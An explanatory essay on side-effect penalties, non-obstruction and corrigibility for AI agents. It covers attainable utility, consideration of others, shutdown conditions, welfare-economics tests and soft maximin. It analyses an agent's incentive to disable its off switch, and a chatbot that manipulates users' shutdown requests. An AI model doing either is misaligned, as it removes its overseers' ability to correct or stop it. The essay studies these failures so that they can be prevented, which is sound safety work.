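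Turner and colleagues penalize gains in attainable utility as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be shut down will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for almost every goal. Turner and colleagues tested several versions of their penalty, and the table shows three of the tests.

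| Version of the penalty | Leaves the off switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Doesn't block a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, all changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction from the start, all changes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Starting state, all changes | No | Yes | No |

In two other tests, every version kept a crate out of a corner and avoided bumping into a person, while an agent with no penalty did neither.

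The result of the off-switch test also depends on how far ahead the comparison goes. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch makes this goal worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it makes the goal worth 249, so comparing only the next action gives a penalty of 1. If the agent must instead do nothing for long enough after each option, waiting leads to shutdown and the penalty is close to 250. Turner and colleagues therefore simulate several steps of inaction after each option. Lindner and colleagues object that this misjudges actions that need a follow-up. For example, an agent that jumps can't prepare to land in the simulation.

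The worst gain has the same weakness as the losses-only penalty when the goals are the agent's own, because disabling the off switch doesn't make any of them harder to achieve. If the goals belonged to people who might want to switch the agent off, as they do under non-obstruction, disabling it would count as a loss.

Penalizing gains also discourages improvements. An agent that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job would be penalized for doing so, which Lindner and colleagues consider a mistake. Penalizing gains also worsens the problem in the open-door example. Once the door is open, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so closing the door changes what is attainable. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for opening the door and again for closing it.

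A penalty that measures the size of a change but not its value can also favor the more harmful side effect. In another example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of its waste. If one reaction releases one ton of toxic waste and another releases three tons of oxygen, the penalty favors the toxic one. No value of β corrects this, because β multiplies both masses equally.

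### One large loss among a hundred goals

Suppose there are 100 goals, and an action reduces one of them by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. The average loss is 10/100 = 0.1, while a penalty equal to the worst loss would be 10. The next table compares this action with several others.

| Effect on the 100 goals | Total gain | Average loss | Average absolute change | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
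| One loses 10 | −10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Each loses 0.1 | −10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One gains 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One loses 10, the rest gain 1 | 89 | 0.1 | 1.09 | 10 |
| Each loses 10 | −1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Relative reachability gives the first two rows the same penalty, and attainable utility preservation gives the first three the same penalty. If β is 1 and the action earns a task reward of 1, an agent with either penalty would sacrifice the one goal for a net reward of 0.9. Raising β above 10 would prevent this, but would also rule out the action that causes every goal a barely noticeable loss of 0.1. Adding 900 goals that the action doesn't affect would reduce the average loss to 0.01.

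The worst loss, by contrast, ignores how many goals are harmed. It is 10 whether one goal loses 10 or all of them do, so penalizing it gives an agent that has already harmed one goal that much no reason to spare the rest. A penalty that added half of each measure would be 5.05 for the first row, 0.1 for the second and 10 for the last, which is a more sensible order.

The two measures do agree on whether there is any loss at all. If A is the average loss and W the worst loss over n goals, then

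W/n ≤ A ≤ W

so one is zero exactly when the other is. With a large enough β, both would rule out every loss as long as the agent had some option that avoided one. They differ only when the agent can trade losses against its task reward.

Averaging losses makes sense if only one of the goals will turn out to be correct. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes side effects as part of a game in which a person reveals the AI's objective only after the AI has started acting. The AI's best strategy is to maximize its expected performance over the plausible objectives. If each of 100 goals is equally likely to be the right one, a loss of 10 on one of them is a 1% chance of losing 10, so the average, 0.1, is the correct expected loss. But if the goals belong to 100 different people, one of them will certainly lose 10. The same distinction separates Armstrong's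 rival reward functions from several objectives that all matter.

Averaging also has an empirical justification, because side effects often damage many goals at once. Turner and colleagues point out that spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor. In their experiments, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals prevented side effects, which they take as evidence that attainable utilities are correlated. This is encouraging for stuck crates and spilled paint, but less so for something that matters to only one person, such as a family photograph, because its loss would affect few other goals.

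Earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein includes a penalty that does use a maximum. The penalty is defined over a large collection of utility functions, meant to include everything people might care about. It equals the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the expected value of any of them, given any set of background facts. A large effect on one utility function therefore counts in full, even if the effects on the others are small. But the penalty also counts improvements, so it needs exemptions for desired effects, such as leaving the content of the AI's message out of the calculation.

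A maximum over every state brings back the problem that relative reachability was designed to solve. If we replace the average in its formula with the largest loss, we get exactly unreachability:

maxₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0) = 1 − R(s; s′)

To see this, let x be the default state s′. Its reachability from itself is 1, so the loss is 1 − R(s; s′). No other choice of x gives a larger loss, because the agent could travel from s to s′ and then on to x. So R(s; x) is at least R(s; s′) · R(s′; x), and the loss for x is at most R(s′; x) · (1 − R(s; s′)), which can't exceed 1 − R(s; s′).

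The box experiment therefore compared a worst loss with an average loss, and the average did better. Every irreversible action makes at least one exact state unreachable, so its worst loss over all states is always 1. A worst-loss penalty would work better with a short list of goals that people care about. If the list contained only "move the box back to the middle of the room", pushing the box into the corner would be a loss and pushing it to the right would not. However, someone would have to write the list, and impact penalties were supposed to avoid that work.

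### Counting other people's losses

The goals in these penalties are things that the agent itself could do. An agent that leaves with the only key to a building keeps its own options open, but nobody else can get in. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the effect on others. In its basic setup, others act in the same environment after the agent finishes its task. The agent doesn't need to know who they are, but it has a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). V(s) is the reward that someone with that value function could expect from state s.

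When the agent finishes in state s, having started in s₀, it receives its own reward weighted by α₁ and an extra term weighted by α₂, its "caring coefficient". Leaving aside discounting, the extra term takes one of three forms:

- Expected value: Σ P(V) · V(s)
- Worst case: the lowest V(s) among all value functions with a nonzero probability
- Losses relative to the start: Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(s₀))

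The expected-value form is a weighted total, and the worst-case form is maximin. The third form doesn't reward the agent for raising any V above its starting value. Because min(V(s), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) minus the loss, this form is a constant minus the average loss. It is therefore the same kind of penalty as relative reachability, with the starting state as the default and other agents' values in place of reachability. None of the three forms uses the worst loss.

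Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also suggest using the expected value of the worst-off agent, with each agent's value multiplied by its own caring coefficient before taking the minimum. This works as intended when the values are negative, as they are when each step gives a reward of -1. If the values were positive, a larger coefficient would make an agent look better off, so the rule would be less likely to protect it.

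The doll experiment shows how the three forms differ. Several agents enter a grid from different places, and each wants to play with a doll and then leave it somewhere for the next one. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The first agent has α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10. With the expected-value reward, it moves the doll closer to most of the others. With the worst-case reward, it puts the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. With the third reward, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm agent 6.

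A simpler version with a straight corridor shows why. Suppose five other agents enter at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the doll starts at position 9.

| Where the doll ends | Steps for each agent | Average steps | Most steps | Average loss from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Position 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 5 | 3.8 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Position 9, the start | 9, 8, 7, 6, 1 | 6.2 | 9 | 0 |

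Position 2 has the lowest average distance and position 5 the lowest maximum distance. Only the starting position leaves no agent worse off. The agent at position 10 would lose 7 steps under the expected-value reward and 4 under the worst-case reward. Under the third reward that agent loses nothing, but four others still walk six to nine steps each to a doll that could have been next to them.

The third reward would not always protect the agent at position 10. If leaving the doll at position 5 saved the first agent 10 steps, the penalty for the average loss of 0.8 would be only 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the first agent would leave the doll there. A penalty based on the worst loss would be 10 × 4 = 40, which would be enough to prevent this.

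Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues write that even with the third reward, an agent might cause negative side effects and do "just enough good to counterbalance them." Whether this is possible depends on what each value function represents. Suppose A and B both start with a value of 5, are equally likely, and have separate value functions. If the agent's actions leave A with 3 and B with 8, the extra term is ½ · 3 + ½ · 5 = 4, compared with 5 if the agent had changed nothing. B's gain doesn't offset A's loss. But in the paper, a single value function can also combine several agents. If one function is the sum of A's and B's values, it rises from 10 to 11 and the penalty is zero. A gain of 2 for B would have been enough to offset A's loss, and any further gain adds nothing to the extra term.

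The remark is therefore true within a value function but not between value functions. It applies even to one person's affairs, since breaking someone's vase and tidying their kitchen may leave that person's value unchanged. It also applies to risks, because each V is an expected value, so a chance of benefit can cancel a chance of harm. A designer who wants to prevent a particular loss has to give it its own value function.

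The paper's Craft-World experiments vary how much weight the agent gives to other agents' rewards, but they do not compare the three reward designs. Craft-World is a grid based on Minecraft where agents gather wood and tools, and need a key to enter a factory and make a box. In one experiment, two agents act at the same time and there is only one key. The first agent receives its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's reward.

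| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the coefficient α₂ is in its lowest range, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second loses 100 because it can't make its box. In the middle range, the first agent returns the key on its way out. The first agent loses 1 and the second gains 90, so returning the key is worthwhile once α₂ passes 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, so the first loses 8 and the second gains 8.

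The two considerate policies have the same total and the same worst level, so they tie under both the sum and maximin, but comparing them with a default can separate them. The second agent never has to wait when it uses the key first, so it would presumably also have received −25 if the first agent hadn't been there. Measured against that default, the middle policy harms the second agent by 8, and only the last policy leaves it no worse off. If the default is instead that the first agent keeps the key, both policies are large gains for the second agent.

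Caring more doesn't always raise the total. In another experiment, the agents act one after the other, and the first can carry extra wood to the factory for the second. The total is highest at a middle value of α₂. At higher values, the first agent makes large sacrifices to save the second an equal or smaller amount of work.

A high coefficient for one agent can also harm another agent. In another example, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. If the first agent's coefficient for agent 2 is 0, it cuts through the garden, and if the coefficient is 1, it walks around. If the coefficient is 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the longer path too.

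The clearest case of an average hiding a concentrated loss is in the paper's appendix. An agent has to choose where to leave a mail-room key that five others may need, and its extra reward depends on how many of them can reach it. With α₂ = 1, it leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. With α₂ = 5, it chooses a room that four can enter. Agent E is then shut out completely, but the average is only a fifth below its maximum. With α₂ = 25, the agent leaves the key in the common area, where all five can reach it.

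These rewards also have practical problems. If the extra term is negative, the agent may avoid it by never finishing its task. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected-value reward if there is no discounting, every step has a cost and the agent always has some way to finish. They leave open how an agent would learn realistic value functions for other people and how to put those values on comparable scales.

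### How strong the penalty should be

The obvious way to choose the coefficient is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow. A designer might lower the coefficient a million times with no effect, and the next reduction might take the agent straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. For some tasks there may be no safe range.

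Penalties for language-model agents can also lead to inaction. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compared agents on matched tasks with and without a harm penalty, which consisted of a lower score and repeated feedback about harm. Some agents found safer ways to help, such as using narrower permissions. Others made no change, including in one case where the change would have been safe.

That experiment tested how agents respond to a penalty. Most work on unrequested changes by language-model agents has also evaluated agents rather than trained them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *RLVP* (2026) is an exception that trains agents with a penalty for breaking specific rules, such as a requirement to read something before modifying it. On one benchmark, this reduced harmful actions about sixfold without significantly changing task success, although the small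 model rarely succeeded with or without the penalty. Rules like these don't require a default, but they protect only what someone thought to write a rule about.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the coefficient while the agent is working. Their penalty is modeled on attainable utility preservation, but the auxiliary goals are replaced by overseers, which can be smaller AI models or any other source of scores. If qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

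Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The agent picks the action that maximizes utility minus λ times this penalty. After each decision, the system observes a harm ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the average harm the designer will tolerate and η is the step size. So λ rises after a harmful action and falls slowly after safe ones.

Overman and Bayati prove that after T decisions, the average harm is at most

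α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the initial coefficient and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. With α = 0.05, λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 10 and η = 0.1, it is about 0.15 after 1,000 decisions and 0.06 after 10,000.

The proof requires that the default action never causes harm, which isn't true for the car on the highway. It also requires every other action to differ from the default in at least one overseer's score, since otherwise no λ could discourage it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a safe default can be hard to specify, and that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The coefficient rises only after harm occurs, which is too late if the first harm is irreversible.

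The method's penalty also adds up the overseers' scores, so one overseer whose score changes by 5 counts the same as ten whose scores each change by 0.5. The guarantee averages harm over time. An average of 0.05 allows one completely harmful action in every twenty, and all of those actions could harm the same person.

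## Requiring that no goal ends below its default

An average can hide a large loss to one goal or one person. A stricter rule requires that every goal in a chosen set fare at least as well with an AI on as with it off. Alex Turner (2020), in *Non-Obstruction*, calls an AI that meets this rule non-obstructive. He proposed the idea to explain why people want corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them.

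Attainable utility preservation measures how well the agent could pursue various goals, while non-obstruction measures how well a person could. Let S be the set of goals. Each goal P is a payoff function, which assigns a number to every way things could turn out, so a single goal may already weigh several objectives against one another. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S

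Here V_P(on) is the payoff under P that a person can expect after turning the AI on, given how the AI will behave. V_P(off) is the payoff under P they can expect without it. With "off" as the default, the rule requires the worst gain to be at least zero.

Both values depend on the human policy function, pol, which takes a goal P and returns the plan the person would follow if P were their goal. This dependence lets the definition cover manipulation. Turner imagines asking an AI for help buying shoes and ending up with blue ones regardless of what one first wanted. Such an AI lowers the attainable utility of nearly every preference about shoes without forcing anyone to buy anything.

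### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner illustrates the rule with a small game. If the person leaves the AI off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they turn it on, the AI chooses among pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends. Suppose S contains three goals with these payoffs:

| Goal | Pancakes | Donuts | Dogs | Best with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes first | 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
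| Donuts first | 6 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Dogs first | 6 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The next table shows the gains from using each AI compared with leaving it off, with the goals in the same order. The AI in the last row asks the person which of the three they want and provides it.

| What the AI does | Gains | Total gain | Worst gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes pancakes | 16, −4, −4 | 8 | −4 |
| Makes donuts | 0, 0, −8 | −8 | −8 |
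| Provides dogs | −2, −8, 0 | −10 | −8 |
| Asks the person | 16, 0, 0 | 16 | 0 |

Making pancakes raises the total but obstructs two goals. In Turner's original game, every choice obstructs some goal because the person has no further move once the AI is on. If the AI asks the person, they get another move. The AI's policy is the same for every goal, but the person's answer depends on their goal, so the result does too.

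For a larger set of goals, Turner draws a graph with the goals along the horizontal axis and the person's attainable utility on the vertical axis. One line shows the values with the AI off. He draws it nearly flat, because people can make some progress toward most goals by themselves. A second line shows the values with the AI on. For an AI that only maximizes paperclips, this line spikes at "paperclips" and is close to zero everywhere else. For an AI that helps with most things but prevents torture, it is above the first line except at "torture". An AI is non-obstructive if the second line is not below the first for any goal in S.

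### Not knowing the goal

Turner argues that even if designers could align an AI perfectly with any goal they chose, they wouldn't know which goal to choose. But if S contains the true goal, an AI that leaves no goal in S below its default doesn't leave the true one below its default either. Designers don't have to identify the true goal or estimate how likely each candidate is. As with the weights on objectives, the expected gain can't be negative, whatever probabilities they assign to the candidates.

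The guarantee is modest, since even a calculator meets it. It also requires S to contain the true goal. A larger S is more likely to contain it, but every added goal restricts the AI further. If S includes torture, for example, the AI may not get in a torturer's way. Turner leaves out goals such as "no AI is ever activated", which any AI would obstruct. The guarantee also depends on how good the default is. If another AI is about to kill everyone, an AI that kills everyone first still meets the requirement, because it leaves no goal below its default.

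Non-obstruction protects what people are able to achieve, but it doesn't guarantee what they end up with. Suppose the university department can stay at (4, 4, 4) with or without an AI, and the AI adds the option of (9, 9, 1). This AI obstructs no goal, because a department that cared only about originality could decline. If the department accepts, originality still falls by 3. An AI that imposed (9, 9, 1) would produce the same outcome, but it would obstruct the goal of originality.

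### Keeping the ability to switch the AI off

If people can switch off an AI that gets in their way, it should be less likely to obstruct them. Carey and Everitt (2023) prove what this requires in *Human Control*, using a model where the AI acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI acts again. The AI is obedient if it shuts down whenever the person requests it. The person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever they would expect continuing to be worse than shutting down, given what they know.

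They prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's goals and behavior that preserves vigilance. If the person is vigilant and the AI is obedient, the AI keeps running only when continuing is expected to be at least as good as shutting down, so on average it does no worse than shutdown. Conversely, if the AI ever disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, that case is arbitrarily bad for some goal.

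An AI that works out what people want can still be obstructive. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates users who like it into requesting shutdown and users who dislike it into letting it continue. It then does the opposite of what each user requests, so they all get the outcome they wanted. But if a user's goal changed to being obeyed, that user would be better off with the chatbot shut down.

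Carey and Everitt also use a different default, comparing the AI with shutting it down after it has acted, while Turner compares it with never turning it on. Suppose people would have a utility of 0 without the AI. The AI makes itself indispensable, so their utility is −5 while it runs and −10 if it is shut down. It passes Carey and Everitt's test, because −5 is better than −10, but fails Turner's. To rule this out, Carey and Everitt add a separate condition, caution, which requires that shutting down have an expected utility of at least 0.

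These conditions are hard to build into a real system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) objects that the approach assumes access to an explicit baseline for human utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts shutdown, but relies on the original goal to keep people informed and make shutdown harmless.

### Collman's objections

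Joe Collman, whom Turner thanks for comments on the essay, replied that the rule isn't what he wants from an AI. The rule permits gains of (+1, 0, …, 0) and forbids gains of (−1, +10, …, +10). With 100 equally likely goals, the expected gain is 0.01 for the first option and 9.89 for the second. Someone would have to be more than 83% sure that the first goal was the true one to prefer the first option.

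The rule also protects any goal that the default serves well. Collman expects people to become very good at optimizing, with or without a particular AI, but thinks they may optimize for the wrong target. His example is a world mistakenly optimized for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. Suppose that without the AI, people would create this world whichever goal in S they really had. It is worth 1,000 under the hairstyle goal and 100 under every other goal. If they paused to reflect, they could create a world worth 600 under every goal. An AI that helped them pause would obstruct the hairstyle goal by 400. An AI that locked in a slightly improved hairstyle world, still worth 1,000 under the hairstyle goal but 110 under the others, would obstruct no goal. Collman adds that this second AI might have to act early and irreversibly, before people could recognize their mistake.

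Even giving people information can violate the rule. Suppose people can't tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan is worth 100 under Q but only 40 under P. The AI knows of a compromise worth 99 under Q and 90 under P. Because they are unsure, they would switch to the compromise if the AI told them about it. That would lower the value under Q by 1, so the rule forbids the AI from telling them.

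Turner doubted that the default would be so uneven. V_P(off) is what people could achieve if P were their goal and they pursued it, so people who wanted something other than 1980s hairstyles would normally work toward what they wanted. Collman answered that people can aim at one goal and hit another, and that pol has to include such mistakes. Assuming that people are competent would make the default more even, but the AI could then leave them in a situation that only very competent people would survive. Turner and Collman therefore disagree mostly about how badly people would pursue their goals without the AI.

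Turner also replied that non-obstruction is a way of thinking about what corrigibility achieves, not a constraint for an AI to optimize under. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which aren't a method for getting to the moon. This answers the worry that an AI following the rule would lock in a mistake, since nobody is proposing to give an AI the rule, but it doesn't answer the case of P and Q. If a good adviser would tell people about the compromise, then a definition that counts telling them as obstruction poorly describes what people want from an AI, even if no AI ever uses it.

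### Allowing a small loss

After the two discussed the problem, Collman reported that they agreed it was real and that Turner had suggested allowing a small margin. For example, the AI might have to preserve at least 98% of each goal's default:

V_P(on) ≥ 0.98 · V_P(off)

Collman thought this requirement would handle the likely cases. The table applies it to his examples, using two possible defaults for the goal that loses 1.

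| Example | Default of the goal that loses | With the AI | Share kept | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of (−1, +10, …, +10), low default | 20 | 19 | 95% | No |
| Gains of (−1, +10, …, +10), high default | 100 | 99 | 99% | Yes |
| Telling people about the compromise | 100 | 99 | 99% | Yes |
| Pausing to reflect | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | No |

The margin answers the first objection when the loss is small compared with the default, but it answers the second only when avoiding the mistake requires no goal to give up much. Collman argues that reflecting for a few thousand years could sacrifice quite a lot of attainable utility, but probably less than 2% of it. If so, an AI with a 2% margin could help people pause. If the better world requires giving up 40% of what the hairstyle goal would have had, a 2% margin still leaves the mistake in place. Collman would like a way to calculate the margin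 that a given set of goals needs, and suspects that something strange is going on if the answer is as high as 80%.

A margin also makes the rule depend partly on how we measure the scores. Tripling a goal's scores has no effect, because both sides of the inequality triple. But adding 80 to every score in the first row of the table turns 20 and 19 into 100 and 99, and the same one-point loss becomes acceptable. If the default is −100, the inequality requires a score of at least −98, so the margin requires an improvement instead of allowing a loss. A fixed allowance, such as 2 points per goal, depends on the units but not on where zero is.

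A 2% margin can also permit large losses. It would allow about 160 million deaths if a goal's score were the number of people alive. Small losses also accumulate if the default is reset each time. If each new AI may lower a goal's score by 2% relative to a world containing the previous AI, the score can fall below half of its original level after 35 rounds.

Companies already use rules of this kind where the scores have a natural zero and the stakes are low. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) considers a technology company that wants text messages to keep more users without making guardrail outcomes, such as messaging costs, much worse. The method uses experimental data to choose a policy that maximizes the main outcome, subject to a limit on risk. The company sets this limit, α, which is the highest allowed chance that any guardrail falls below its required share of the baseline. A required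 share of 100% gives the strict rule, and 98% gives Turner's margin.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) applies a slightly looser version of the strict rule to reinforcement learning from existing data. Users choose how to weight the objectives. The method considers only policies that, with high probability, are no worse than the existing policy on any objective, up to a small error, and looks for the one with the highest weighted total. This restriction is meant to protect against mistakes users may make when they specify what to maximize. The method would exclude a policy with gains of (−1, +10, …, +10), however high its weighted total, if the loss of 1 exceeded the allowed error.

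### Pareto improvements and compensation

Economists had a similar argument in the 1930s. Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws removed protections for domestic grain, which made bread cheaper but harmed landowners. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued that one could call the repeal a gain for the whole community only by treating the people affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins considered it unwarranted to compare different people's gains and losses in this way. Without such comparisons, only a Pareto improvement clearly counts as progress. In *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, Friedman points out that almost no change affecting many people is a Pareto improvement.

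Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* stresses that nobody has to pay. Economists therefore also call a change that passes a potential Pareto improvement. Kaldor regarded whether landowners should receive compensation as a political question, not an economic one.

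Non-obstruction is the Pareto test with goals in place of people, and Collman's objection to it resembles Friedman's. If the gains were sums of money, (−1, +10, …, +10) would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, because one winner could pay the loser 1 and keep 9. It would also satisfy non-obstruction if the AI made sure that the winner paid. But when the goals are competing guesses about what one person wants, there is nobody to pay, and that person loses 1 if the first guess is correct.

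With money and free transfers, a change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test exactly when the total gain is positive, but with objectives the test can give a different answer. An agent can't compensate content diversity with ad revenue, but it can move resources back to diversity. In the recommender example, moving from (3, 3, 5, 5) to about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) lowers the total but passes the test, because the resources now in use could instead produce (5, 5, 5, 5), which is at least as good as the start on every objective. Moving from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 5, 5, 5) raises the total but fails, because the starting point already uses all the resources and no redistribution could restore both 7s without losses elsewhere. Lozada (2021) proves a similar result for economies with production, where a change that increases the total amounts of goods passes Kaldor's test even if it makes everyone worse off.

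The test can also approve both a change and its reverse, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose situation x gives Adam and Eve utilities of (8, 2), which redistributing goods could change to (4, 7). Situation y gives them (3, 6), which redistribution could change to (9, 3). Moving from x to y passes, because (9, 3) is better for both than (8, 2). Moving back also passes, because (4, 7) is better for both than (3, 6). The no-loss rule rejects both moves, since each makes someone worse off. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes and its reverse fails. In 1950, Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter condition, that the new situation offer better possibilities for every way of distributing the goods.

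*Harming Irreparably* criticizes the use of the test to defend financial liberalization. It argues that economists promoted these policies knowing the policies would harm many people, that the harm often fell on the most vulnerable, and that some of it was avoidable. A test based on possible payments gives losers no protection when nobody pays them. Non-obstruction protects them, but it also blocks every change for which full compensation is impossible.

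### Counting losses case by case

The Pareto test compares people or goals one at a time. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, instead compares cases one at a time. For each case, it asks how well off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action. The harm is the expected size of the shortfall:

harm = E[max(0, U_default − U_actual)]

The benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. The expected gain in utility over the default is always the benefit minus the harm.

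A hypothetical disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, 30 percentage points better than no treatment. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived, so its harm is 0 and its benefit is 0.3. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so its harm is 0.1 and its benefit is 0.4. Non-obstruction can't distinguish between the treatments because it compares expected payoffs, and both raise the chance of survival equally.

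To see how this differs from counting losses by objective, suppose a reservoir is managed for two objectives, power and irrigation, and utility is their sum. The year is equally likely to be wet or dry.

| Policy | Gains in a wet year | Gains in a dry year | Expected total gain | Worst expected gain | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | (−2, −2) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | (3, −2) | (3, −2) | 1 | −2 | 0 |

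Policy A raises the expected score on both objectives, but it does 4 points of harm in a dry year, or 2 on average. Policy B always sacrifices irrigation for power, but the total rises every year, so its counterfactual harm is zero. The two policies have the same expected total gain. Detecting both kinds of loss requires comparing each objective with its default in each case, which is stricter than either measure alone.

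Richens and colleagues penalize harm rather than forbid it. Their agent maximizes U − λ · harm, where λ is its aversion to harm. With any positive λ, it prefers treatment 1 to treatment 2. If only treatment 2 is available, it prefers treating patients to leaving them untreated when λ is below 3.

Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. Maximizing the expected improvement in symptoms gives a dose of 19.3 mg per day. Raising λ to 100 reduces the dose to 17.3 mg. Close to the maximum, small improvements come with large increases in harm, and a dose that is 2% less effective on average does 90% less harm. They call this an example of Goodhart's law.

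Penalizing risk isn't a substitute for penalizing harm. In another example, an assistant manages Alice's investment and can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An agent that penalizes variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, and may cancel the investment instead. It can't distinguish losses it causes from losses Alice would have had anyway. An agent that penalizes harm relative to leaving the investment alone never lowers her expected return.

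The choice of default also matters. If the default action would have helped someone, not taking it counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues argue that failing to benefit a person isn't enough to count as harm, and their default utility can be the level the person would have without the benefit.

A case-by-case comparison also requires more knowledge than a comparison of averages, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. A trial of treatment 2 would show that 20% of treated patients die and 50% of untreated patients recover. From those figures, the harm could be anywhere from 0, if every treated patient who died would also have died without treatment, to 0.2, if all of them would have lived. Only a causal model of how the treatment works can narrow this range to a single value, 0.1.

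## Maximin and its softened forms in training

A rule against losses can reject an outcome, but a system that learns by trial and error must also compare imperfect outcomes. Maximin ranks them by the worst-served objective alone. Several training methods therefore soften it so that this objective has the most influence but the others still count.

### Soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, apply a function to each objective's score and add up the results. The function that did best overall in their tests is

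f(x) = ln(x + 1) when x > 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) when x ≤ 0

Soft maximin gives diminishing returns for larger gains and a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of a loss. If we read the scores as gains over a default of zero, gains of (1, 0) are worth ln 2, or about 0.69. Gains of (9, −2) are worth ln 10 + 1 − e², or about −4.09. Soft maximin therefore ranks (1, 0) higher, although its total gain is 1 and the total for (9, −2) is 7.

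| Gains | Total gain | Worst gain | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (9, −2) | 7 | −2 | −4.09 |
| (5, 5, −3) | 7 | −3 | −15.5 |
| (96, 96, −0.1) | 191.9 | −0.1 | 9.04 |

The last two rows show the university department's moves from (4, 4, 4) to (9, 9, 1) and to (100, 100, 3.9). Both moves fail the no-loss test, but soft maximin rejects only the first, which lowers originality by 3 points. It also accepts Collman's gains of (−1, +10, …, +10).

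The gain needed to offset a loss grows very quickly with the size of the loss. A loss of 1 on one objective requires a gain of about 4.6 on another, a loss of 2 requires about 594, and a loss of 3 requires about 194 million. Near zero, gains and losses count almost equally, so the rule behaves like a plain sum.

The choice of units therefore matters. If we divide all the department's scores by ten, the gains of (5, 5, −3) become (0.5, 0.5, −0.3), which are worth about 0.46, so the move is now acceptable under soft maximin, though it wasn't before. Smith and colleagues designed the function for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3. They suggest rescaling each objective to fit that range, but didn't test this.

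Some other ways of smoothing the minimum can give a lower value when one score rises and the rest stay the same. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) smooths the maximum with a weighted average that gives a score of J a weight proportional to exp(αJ), so high scores dominate. Replacing α with −α gives a smooth minimum. With α = 1, the smooth minimum is 0.27 for (1, 0) but only 0.14 for (3, 0), because raising the higher score also reduces its weight. The rule would reject a Pareto improvement. Soft maximin can't do this, because f always rises with x.

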